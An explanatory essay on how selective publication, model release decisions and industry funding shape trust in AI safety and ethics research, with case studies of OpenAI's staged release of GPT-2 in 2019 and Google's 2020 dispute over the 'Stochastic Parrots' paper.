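# How publication, model release and industry ties affect trust in AI safety and ethics research

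## How outsiders come to trust a safety or ethics claim

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended, and how to prevent it. AI ethics research overlaps with it and covers issues such as bias, privacy and developers' responsibilities. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train many of the most capable models and also produce much of the research on what those models might do. They choose which of their findings to publish and who else may examine their models, and they fund or work with some of the academics who might otherwise check them.

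A company makes a safety claim when it justifies a decision about a model by saying the model is dangerous, safe enough or adequately protected. Examples are "too dangerous to release" and "safe enough to sell." Regulators, journalists, customers and other researchers have to decide how far to believe these claims, but the company holds most of the evidence.

### Credibility and warrant

"Trust" in a claim can refer to its credibility or its warrant, and a claim can have one without the other. Credibility is how much people believe the claim, with or without good reason. Warrant is the good reason people have to believe it, given the evidence they can see or have someone check.

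Suppose a company announces that its new chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help making a weapon. Newspapers repeat the figure and most readers accept it, although nobody outside the company has seen the requests or the replies. The claim has high credibility but little warrant. Now suppose the company gives the same chatbot and the full list of requests to several university groups, and each of them also gets 99%. The claim now has strong warrant, but its credibility is low because the public remembers a promise the company broke the year before and dismisses the results.

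Some audiences also have stronger grounds for trusting a claim than others. The university groups have stronger grounds than a newspaper reader, who has to rely on them.

### Four grounds for belief

An outsider can come to believe a safety claim by rerunning the test, inspecting the evidence, relying on an examiner who saw the evidence, or judging the speaker's incentives and record. These methods differ mainly in how much the outsider must take on faith.

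Outsiders have the least to take on trust when they can rerun the test behind a claim. To rerun a test of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, they need the test questions, a way to score the answers, and access to the model. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run, study and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its training data and code are not public. Outsiders can run the developer's own test on such a model, change the questions, or retrain it a little to see whether it still refuses the same requests. They can do much less with a closed model because they can use it only through the developer's service, if at all, and the company can change the model or the filters around it from one week to the next.

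In 2023 a group posted a paper claiming a room-temperature superconductor. Other groups tried to replicate the result, and within a couple of weeks further papers seemed to have debunked it, according to *Preprinting in AI Ethics*, an article in Communications of the ACM. Outsiders cannot replicate results this way for a model that only its maker holds. Even when they can replicate a test score, that leaves open whether the test measures anything dangerous.

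When outsiders can't rerun a test, they may still be able to inspect the evidence, including the method, the transcripts, and the failures as well as the successes. Developers publish some of this evidence in a system card, their own report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. The academic equivalent is a paper, which may or may not be peer reviewed. In peer review, a journal or conference sends the paper to a few specialists, who can ask for changes or advise rejection. A preprint is a paper that researchers post online before peer review, which they sometimes never seek. Computer scientists routinely post preprints, while scholars in the humanities and social sciences do so less often. AI ethics draws on all these disciplines, so its researchers also disagree about posting preprints.

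Preprints spread results fast and in principle let a whole field review them, but *Preprinting in AI Ethics* concedes that the vast majority probably receive no meaningful vetting, and some become influential anyway. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, posted a preprint that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's model GPT-4, and by January 2024 it had 1,183 citations. Peer review doesn't guarantee that a claim is sound either, because reviewers usually read a study without repeating it, and some journals only pretend to review. An author's reputation can also sway the decision. In 1886 the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a paper that was missing Lord Rayleigh's name by accident, then accepted it on learning that the physicist had written it. A system card has no outside editor or referees unless the developer arranges for some,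 so a reader should probably treat it as a preprint written by a company with a commercial interest in the product.

Some evidence cannot be made public because it contains trade secrets or instructions for doing harm, so outsiders must rely on a third-party evaluator to check it. This is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence, and it can examine confidential material and report a conclusion. The public has reason to believe that conclusion only to the extent that it has reason to trust the evaluator. It would want to know how much the evaluator saw and for how long, who paid, and whether the developer could remove sentences from the report.

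When none of this is possible, people fall back on the speaker's incentives and record, and many of them are wary. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports survey data showing that 84% of US adults had at least some confidence that scientists give the public trustworthy information, but 70% expected scientists not to publish a finding that ran counter to the interests of the organisation running the study. Opinion of AI companies is harsher on a related point. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 US adults in which 43% thought the regulations proposed by the AI industry served mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they served mainly to protect the public, and a third were unsure.

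Specialists share some of this wariness. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of people in AI safety and ethics, several experts doubted the rigour or neutrality of industry research. One, a policy manager at a non-profit research organisation, paid for student fellowships at universities, which the manager thought offered ethical oversight and neutrality. Another expert thought the safety community was probably prejudiced against traditional academia because much of the good research had come from elsewhere.

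A claimant's incentives are a weak basis for trust, because an outsider can use them to decide how much to discount a claim but not whether it is true. Incentives are hardest to interpret when a company says its own model is dangerous. The statement advertises how powerful the model is, but it also looks like an admission against interest, which people rightly find more believable than a boast.

### What selective publication does to a good result

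Selective publication means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. A small calculation shows how much this can mislead a reader, even when every published sentence is true.

In a hypothetical test, 90% of safe models pass, and so do 20% of unsafe models. Before seeing any result, an outsider thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The developer names the test in advance, runs it once and reports a pass. At those odds, 100 new models would include 50 safe ones, of which 45 would pass, and 50 unsafe ones, of which 10 would pass. Safe models would account for 45 of the 55 passes, so the outsider's belief that the model is safe should rise from 50% to about 82%.

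Now let the developer run five tests of this kind in private and publish one pass if it gets any. A safe model fails all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so it practically always yields something to publish. An unsafe model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, about 33%, which means that it yields a publishable pass 67% of the time. The belief that a published pass supports is therefore

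0.99999 / (0.99999 + 0.67232) ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. The published report could match the honest one word for word.

| Tests the developer may run in private | Chance that a safe model yields a pass | Chance that an unsafe model yields a pass | Belief in safety after one published pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 60% |
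| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% | 53% |

The figures rest on several assumptions. Models are either safe or unsafe, and the starting belief that a model is safe is 50%. All the tests have the same error rates, and their results are independent once the model's true state is fixed. The developer publishes a pass whenever it has one and never mentions the other results. (The numbers are the same if the developer stops at its first pass.) The reader knows how many tests the developer could have run. The independence assumption matters most. Real safety tests often resemble each other, so an unsafe model that passes one may pass them all, and one that fails one may fail them all. Five similar tests then give the developer fewer than five independent chances at a pass, and the right answer would lie between 60% and 82%.

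A reader who assumes the one published pass came from a test named in advance will put the probability of safety at 82%, when the evidence supports only 60%. This excess credibility can arise without anyone lying. Seeing the four unpublished results could change the reader's estimate much more. Five passes would raise it above 99.9%, while one pass and four failures would lower it to about 0.1%.

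*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in research on social media. In its example, Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. The company had presumably tried other measures over the years, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no Facebook publication about one that failed or backfired. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the ban was the first measure Facebook tried or the first that gave a good result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the second is more likely, but they have to infer this from the lack of published failures because Facebook holds the records.

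The choice can also come earlier, in the design of a study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical thresholds in several studies conducted by Meta, Facebook's parent company, or in collaboration with it. One internal study of benefits to well-being accepted results at p < 0.1, a lenient standard. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. A collaboration on the 2020 US election found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant. Such corrections are good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that the studies of possible harm had to meet a stricter standard than the studies of benefit.

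Preregistration, which means announcing a test before running it, is the standard safeguard against shaping the test to get a desired result. It works less well when a company can first try designs in private, then announce the one that gives the answer it wants.

### Experiments on openness and funding

The best evidence on whether people adjust their trust to a study's funding comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested US specialists in internal medicine with abstracts about three invented drugs. They approached 503 physicians, and 269 answered. They randomly varied the strength of the trial's design and the funding line, which named a drug company, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or was absent.

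Study quality affected the physicians' ratings more than funding did. Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*, a post by the physician and scientist Jalees Rehman, reports that the odds of a higher score for rigour were nearly eight times as great for a strong design as for a weak one. Compared with no funding line, naming a company as the funder multiplied the odds of a higher score by 0.63 for rigour, 0.71 for confidence in the results and 0.68 for willingness to prescribe, where 1 would mean no effect. Compared with NIH funding, the figure for prescribing was 0.52. The effect of company funding is hard to isolate because the industry version also stated that the lead author was a consultant to the company. Rehman also points out that an NIH grant is hard to win, so some physicians may have read it as a mark of quality.

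Later trials did not find the same discount. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners real abstracts from 75 company-funded trials. Adding the funder's name changed confidence by 0.2 points on a scale of 0 to 10, and adding the authors' financial ties as well changed it by −0.4. Both results are compatible with no effect, but the trial was only large enough to detect a big one. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, had 395 Dutch psychiatrists complete a similar survey about an invented antipsychotic. Average credibility was 4.64 out of 10 with an industry disclosure and 4.76 without, again no clear difference, even though the psychiatrists agreed strongly (8.0 out of 10) that a drug company can influence results. They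 rated a negative result as more credible than a positive one, at 5.10 against 4.29.

The editor of the journal that published Kesselheim's study argued in an editorial that a trial's validity should rest on its design and data, whoever paid, but readers never see all of either. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* argues that discounting company-funded work is rational if withheld data and unpublished failures are more common in it, while acknowledging that nobody knows how large the discount should be. There is some evidence that they are more common. In a count of cardiovascular trials from 2000 to 2005, cited by Scientific American, 67.2% of those with only for-profit funding favoured the newer treatment, compared with 49.0% of those with non-profit funding. Companies might pick more promising treatments to test, so the gap does not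 measure bias exactly. Still, a reader who discounts a single favourable result from an interested party is roughly following the five-test calculation.

People's stated views on openness are clearer than their behaviour. Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022) surveyed 504 people in Germany about practices such as sharing data and materials in *Open science and public trust in science*. According to the summary in ZBW's *Open Science and the trust of the public in science*, 74% said that they trust findings more when researchers publish the underlying data. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* reports a 2019 American poll of 1,253 adults, in which 68% said that open data and methods matter when they decide whether to believe a finding, and 55% said so of peer review.

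Rosman and colleagues then ran an experiment with 588 other people, who each read four invented study summaries that differed in openness and in public or private funding. This time, the effects of openness on trust were inconsistent. A later review of the field, *The societal impact of Open Science*, counts the experiment as inconclusive. The researchers had also expected openness to reduce any distrust of privately funded research, but they found no evidence that it did, which is discouraging for a company that hopes to regain trust by publishing more.

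Other experiments suggest that a signal works only on people who understand it. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022) tested badges for open practices on 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public, and the badges had a weaker effect on trust among the public. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) showed research summaries to people with doctorates and to laypeople, in four groups of about 90. Both audiences had more confidence in studies with about 1,000 participants than in studies with about 10. Preregistration did not raise either audience's confidence, although it is the safeguard aimed most directly at tests that go unreported.

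These results apply only partly to AI research. The physicians were reading a familiar kind of study in a familiar format, but most people who hear that a model is safe have no comparable training in judging safety tests. The funding experiments also varied whether readers learned of a company's involvement, whereas a system card always carries the developer's name, and there is usually no publicly funded equivalent to compare it with. Finally, a reader could take a refusal to release a model's weights as a sign of either concealment or care, because releasing them might cause harm, while sharing a psychology study's data usually doesn't.

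*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, by Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, comes closest to directly testing how outsiders come to trust such claims. It used short invented descriptions of companies and found that transparency and public communication increased trust. But the study measures credibility, which a company can raise by communicating well about weak evidence. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists* found that a US panel followed from 2023 to 2025 viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because respondents thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Publishing more data would not obviously address that concern.

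### The position in 2018

AI researchers themselves had firm expectations about openness by 2018. A publication norm is a field's shared expectation about what researchers publish, when, and with which data and code. In AI, the norm was to put papers online for free and, increasingly, to release the code and datasets with them. Whittlestone and Ovadya, in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, describe this norm as historically strong and cite the reaction to *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that planned to charge for access. In 2018, researchers signed a public statement, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich helped to organise, pledging not to submit to, review for or edit the journal.

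The boycott was about who could read papers and had little to do with danger. But the norm it defended did a lot to help outsiders judge whether a claim was justified, because a sceptic with the paper, the code and enough computing power could rerun the work without asking permission.

Worries about misuse were growing at the same time. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace the resulting disagreement over withholding research to three questions: how the harms of misuse compare with those of secrecy, whether withholding research would stop a determined attacker, and whether much more dangerous systems were close enough to justify practising restraint early. They also note that biology and computer security already had procedures and institutions for restricting risky findings. For AI, they were still asking who should decide what to restrict and who should pay for the process.

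In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, committed to providing public goods, which at that time included publishing most of its research. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The charter contained no test for when a result was too risky to publish and no way for outsiders to check that judgement. Ten months later, OpenAI made such a judgement about its language model GPT-2.

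## GPT-2 is withheld and then released in stages, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model predicts the next word of a text, and can continue any passage a user types in by doing this repeatedly. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included a now well-known sample, a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes that was several coherent paragraphs long.

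OpenAI published test scores to support its claim that GPT-2 handled language better than earlier models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in long passages, GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 8.6, against a previous record of 99 and a human score of about 1 to 2. (Perplexity falls as a model assigns higher probability to the right word.) OpenAI offered much less support for its claim that people could misuse the model. It listed four misuses it feared: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and automating spam and phishing. It did not estimate how likely any of these was, or how much GPT-2 would add to what spammers and propagandists could already do.

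Citing these dangers, OpenAI withheld the full model, its training code and its training data. It published a technical paper, code for generating text, and a model about 8% of the full size. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could rebuild the model. It committed only to discussing the strategy publicly again in six months.

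In May OpenAI called the strategy "staged release", which means releasing a model in steps, by size or by audience, while watching for misuse. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps. The sizes below are in parameters (the model's weights).

| Date in 2019 | Largest public GPT-2 model | Share of full size | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Paper, code for generating text |
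| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detection method |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release, model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | A trained detector, updated report |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts still use those figures.)

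### The arguments of February 2019

Within weeks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, criticised how OpenAI had withheld the model, without taking a position on whether it should have. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement but had not offered it to academics, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. EFF said that a list of risks fell far short of a rigorous risk assessment, and that researchers could not study those risks or look for remedies without the model. It asked OpenAI to at least give academics full access.

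EFF also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure," which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes. With fake text there is no maker to tell and nothing to patch, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF thought delay would increase the danger, because powerful institutions would build their own versions while the public stayed poorly informed.

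Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley thought the comparison was imperfect but worth keeping. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, they argued that it at least makes people ask how much warning a defence needs and who could build it. They wrote the piece for the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations that includes OpenAI. The Partnership on AI later described a practical difficulty. A developer could warn researchers who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one, and checking those claims takes resources and invites accusations of gatekeeping.

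In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang made a broader case for release. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Society has to restrict access to bombs because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone, but knowing that photographs can be faked does protect people. He thought this was why Photoshop did so little damage. By that reasoning, the safest course with GPT-2 was to make its abilities as widely known as possible. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

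Eric Zelikman (2019) replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that fake text does more damage than fake pictures, because people use pictures mostly to back up what they say in words. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. People had spotted fake comments to the US Federal Communications Commission about net neutrality by their nearly identical format, but GPT-2 could write any number of different ones. Zelikman considered several ways for readers to adapt, such as verifying every user's identity or listening only to people they already trusted, and thought the internet would lose something valuable with each.

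Zhang's argument has a real weakness, because a person who knows that comments can be faked still can't tell which ones are, and may end up distrusting all of them. But Zelikman also conceded that he expected a copy of GPT-2 to appear online within a few months, and that the governments and large companies with most to gain from it could build their own. His defence therefore rested less on keeping the model secret than on giving lawmakers some time and starting the debate early.

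### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI published its evidence in a six-month follow-up post on 20 August, a final post on 5 November, and two versions of a longer report by Solaiman and colleagues (2019), *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Four outside partners with access to the unreleased model did some of the work: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The partners were not fully independent, because their contract allowed OpenAI to block publication on safety grounds, but OpenAI published findings that made the model look dangerous.

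Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news articles. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the samples and chosen which to show, imitating a real disinformation operation, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. The figure measures whether readers found the articles believable, not whether the articles changed their opinions or votes.

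For the November report, the Cornell team compared how credible readers found text from models of different sizes. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model, and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. In August it had said that the 72% figure, along with similar results from another laboratory, made it more cautious about releasing language models.

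Both reactions make sense because they concern different things. The August result was about how convincing the text was, while the November comparison was about marginal risk, meaning what a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. By then, those tools included the 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI itself had released. Staged release makes such comparisons awkward because each step raises the baseline for the next. A developer could therefore go from a harmless model to a harmful one without any single step seeming to add much risk.

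The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a smaller set of texts) using material from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models generated propaganda for each position. This showed that extremists with access to the model and some skill could adapt it, but not that any were trying to.

OpenAI built a classifier that identified text from the full model about 95% of the time, a rate too low for a website to rely on. Suppose a site receives a million comments, 10,000 of them written by a language model, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written comments but also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged comments are machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy, the share would be about 91%. OpenAI estimated in August that a working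 system would probably need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy, and it found that fine-tuning a language model made its text harder to detect.

OpenAI also looked for misuse. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases of it being done. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Students rebuild the model

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy describes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he built a version of the full-size model alone around June, using cloud chips he had been given access to. He planned to release it but decided not to, to support the new norm.

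Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a full-size copy of GPT-2 in late August, within about a week of OpenAI's third release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no earlier experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and assembled their own training text by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had done. Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the computing power.

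The students' copy was not exact. OpenAI had never explained how it cleaned its data, and the students could not reach GPT-2's creators despite several attempts. They reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most test datasets, which is reasonable evidence that the models had similar ability. They did not repeat the Cornell survey or the other studies of harm.

The students could replicate GPT-2 because it contained no secret idea. OpenAI had described it as a direct scale-up of its previous model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. Anyone who read the paper knew roughly what to build and needed only the money and effort to build it. The $50,000 of computing power might be too expensive for a lone spammer, but not for a government.

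Withholding kept a full-size model off the public internet for a little over six months. For part of that time, it worked only because several groups that could have published chose not to. Such restraint becomes fragile as the number of groups grows, because once one group publishes the weights, the others' caution no longer protects anyone. If six groups each had an independent 20% chance of publishing, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%.

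A leak can end a staged release even sooner. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's report, describes this case in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) and notes that substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

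People kept using the students' dataset after the dispute. In April 2023 they were downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

### Was it publicity?

Some researchers dismissed the episode as a publicity stunt. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) said that the decision to withhold the model had catapulted OpenAI into the public eye. Journalists had the model before academics did, and OpenAI's announcement ended its section on release strategy with a job advertisement. OpenAI also had a growing commercial interest in its public image. It was a non-profit when it wrote its charter in 2018, and by August 2019 MIT Technology Review was calling it a for-profit lab.

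Other details fit the publicity theory less well. OpenAI admitted that others could reproduce the model and that its own decision might be wrong, which a company that only wanted to exaggerate would have had little reason to do. Even *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a fast.ai post that argued for release, noted how little confidence OpenAI claimed. OpenAI also eventually released the full model.

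Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, calls this the pretext problem. An organisation can overstate a risk to justify secrecy that suits it. She proposes that developers say what a model can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can publicly criticise bad reasons. Crootof, a law professor, was sympathetic to OpenAI and had some ties to it. OpenAI thanked her in its February announcement for comments on a draft, and she thanked two OpenAI employees in her article. Her remedy also depends on outsiders having enough evidence to recognise a bad reason. In this case they could see that OpenAI gained from the attention, but not whether it would have acted differently without it. I would therefore give the charge little weight, especially since it concerns OpenAI's motives and doesn't show how dangerous the model was.

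### Could outsiders check the warning?

EFF complained that OpenAI had blocked independent study, which was partly right but became less so over time. Outsiders could check the quality of GPT-2's writing from the start, because OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each showcase sample took. A researcher writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) thought this disclosure met the field's usual standard. One critic, Zhang, had looked at the wrong page of outputs. When one of GPT-2's creators pointed this out, he amended his article to say that the raw samples were much closer to the showcase ones.

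In May OpenAI added about 250,000 outputs for each model and setting, including the full model. Anyone could train a detector on them or show them to readers in a survey. Cohen still argued that withholding the model held back defences, because the models that generated fake text were the best tools for detecting it. OpenAI's own detector weakens that argument somewhat, because it used RoBERTa, a different language model, and was trained on GPT-2's outputs.

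Nobody can fine-tune a model from its outputs alone, so until the students published their copy, only OpenAI, its partners and the groups with private replicas could test whether extremists could adapt the full model. Such adaptation was one of the more serious dangers, and for six months the public had to take claims about it largely on trust.

### A rehearsal for stronger models

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. Zelikman made a similar argument, calling GPT-2 a good toy example. On this view, whether the model was dangerous hardly matters, because the point was to practise while mistakes had minor consequences.

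OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 changed how some other developers released their models. Hugging Face, which makes language software, held back the large version of a chatbot. The team behind Grover kept its largest models private at first, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a model about as large as those already public. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release had achieved little for GPT-2 itself because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

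The staged release left researchers and hobbyists without the full model for months, and several groups spent money recreating it. People who concluded that OpenAI had raised a false alarm also had a reason to discount the next warning, and commentators brought up GPT-2 again when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The groups that held back in 2019 gave up little, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how competitors would behave with a valuable product at stake.

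### What the lack of observed misuse shows

On the day it released the full model, OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Its February warning had been about the full model, but the search for misuse had covered only the smaller versions and, for roughly ten weeks, the students' copy. The search therefore could not show what would happen after the full release.

Finding no misuse is more reassuring when the search was more likely to detect it. Suppose an observer thought there was a 50% chance that somebody was running a misuse campaign, and that OpenAI had a 30% chance of noticing one. Finding nothing should lower the observer's estimate only to about 41%. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of noticing, the estimate should fall to about 9%. The 30% figure seems closer to the truth for careful operators, because successful fake comments look like ordinary ones and OpenAI's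 own work showed how hard they were to detect. Crude, high-volume machine-written spam would have been easier to notice.

A model half the size of the full GPT-2, with nearly the same credibility score, was public for eleven weeks, and no large surge of generated text came to light. This is evidence against the most alarming reading of the February announcement, that a public model like GPT-2 would quickly fill the internet with generated text. It is much weaker evidence about small, well-run campaigns, and almost none about later, more capable models. It also doesn't show that the delay prevented harm, since the outcome would have been the same if nobody had wanted to misuse GPT-2.

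### New norms for publication

In early March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner at which AI researchers played the review panel of an imaginary company. They had to decide whether to publish hypothetical advances, such as a system that finds software vulnerabilities automatically. Participants noted that refusing to publish might delay similar work elsewhere by only months or years, and that it is easier to avoid starting a dangerous project than to suppress its results.

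Leibowicz and colleagues also surveyed 20 researchers, a sample they call unscientific. One group thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, another favoured review before publication, and a third favoured sharing within trusted groups. The respondents agreed that if the field restricted publication, organisations should follow common standards rather than each inventing their own, as OpenAI had done in February.

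The Partnership on AI later published a white paper with six recommendations for researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals. It also described several ways to delay a release. A developer can publish in stages, announce a fixed date, wait for an outside event such as a rival's publication, or set a date to reconsider. OpenAI had started with something like a date to reconsider and moved to stages in May. Zhang's fixed date would have let outsiders hold OpenAI to a promise.

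In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the good and bad effects their work could have on society. This was much less than GPT-2's critics or defenders had wanted, because authors did not have to withhold anything or let anyone test what they wrote. The Partnership on AI doubted whether researchers, who rarely have training in risk assessment, were the right people to judge these effects, and wondered whether published lists of harms might give bad actors ideas.

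The Partnership on AI also considered having companies review their own research before publication. Such reviews could catch real dangers, and the Partnership pointed out that they could also spare a company legal trouble and bad publicity. But it warned that a company's wish to keep an advance from competitors could distort the decision whether to publish, and that companies might use a restrictive policy to protect intellectual property while presenting it as social responsibility.

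## Google's ethics researchers and company review of papers, 2020 to 2022

Google reviewed its researchers' papers before they could submit them to a journal or conference. In November 2020, managers told the Google employees who had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models to withdraw it or remove their names. One of those employees, Timnit Gebru, co-led the company's 12-person Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had left by 2 December. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

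### What the paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that developers were building ever larger language models without enough thought about the risks. Google had a stake in the subject because its search engine used one such model, BERT.

Bender and colleagues also raised the environmental effects of training language models, citing an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They objected that people in places such as the Maldives would suffer from climate change while nobody built comparable models for their languages.

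Bender and colleagues also criticised the training data. Text from the web over-represents young people and rich countries, and it contains a lot of racist and sexist language. Developers were collecting too much of it to document what it contained. Bender and colleagues recommended making datasets no larger than developers could document.

The title refers to the paper's claim that a language model strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Readers see meaning in fluent text anyway, which makes errors harder to spot and lets extremists easily produce convincing posts. The paper also warned that the push for larger models was drawing effort away from other kinds of language research.

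The paper reported no new experiments. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a long WIRED article, Simonite (2021) describes it as a survey of earlier studies that Mitchell expected people to find boring. The paper mentioned BERT more than a dozen times and also discussed GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2 from Google's competitor OpenAI.

### From approval to the order to withdraw

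Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began the paper in September 2020. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other Google researchers. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, knew about the project by October and told Gebru he would learn from reading it.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces in full two emails in which Gebru and Dean describe the internal review differently. Gebru wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment, and that she had told public relations and policy staff about it before writing it. She wrote that in two months they had only asked her for updates. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper for review one day before the conference deadline, and that Google required two weeks. They could both be right,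 since asking colleagues for comments is different from starting a formal review. Gebru's colleagues said in an open letter, reported by The Swaddle, that Google approved the paper in October and withdrew permission in November. Dean also wrote that the paper had been approved, but before the reviewers had given their feedback.

In mid-to-late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, called Gebru to a meeting at a few hours' notice. She gave Gebru until 27 November to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several members of her team. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable.

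Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing criticisms of the paper, which he was allowed to read to Gebru but not send to her. According to Gebru's notes, the document suggested no specific edits, said the paper treated topics casually and was too bleak, and claimed that Google had engineered all its uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru sent back six pages of replies and asked how she might revise the paper. On 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would withdraw it or remove the Google affiliations.

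### Dismissal or resignation

On 1 December Gebru told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave after taking time to make sure her team was stable. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference.

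Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day. Screenshot's *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google* quotes Kacholia's email, which Gebru had posted on Twitter: "we are accepting your resignation." Dean gave staff the same account, saying Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands.

Gebru replied that she had never resigned and had only asked to discuss a last date after her holiday. Vice adds that Bengio, Gebru's manager, knew of no resignation. Kacholia's email also said that Gebru's employment should end sooner than she had proposed, partly because the message to the mailing list was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager."

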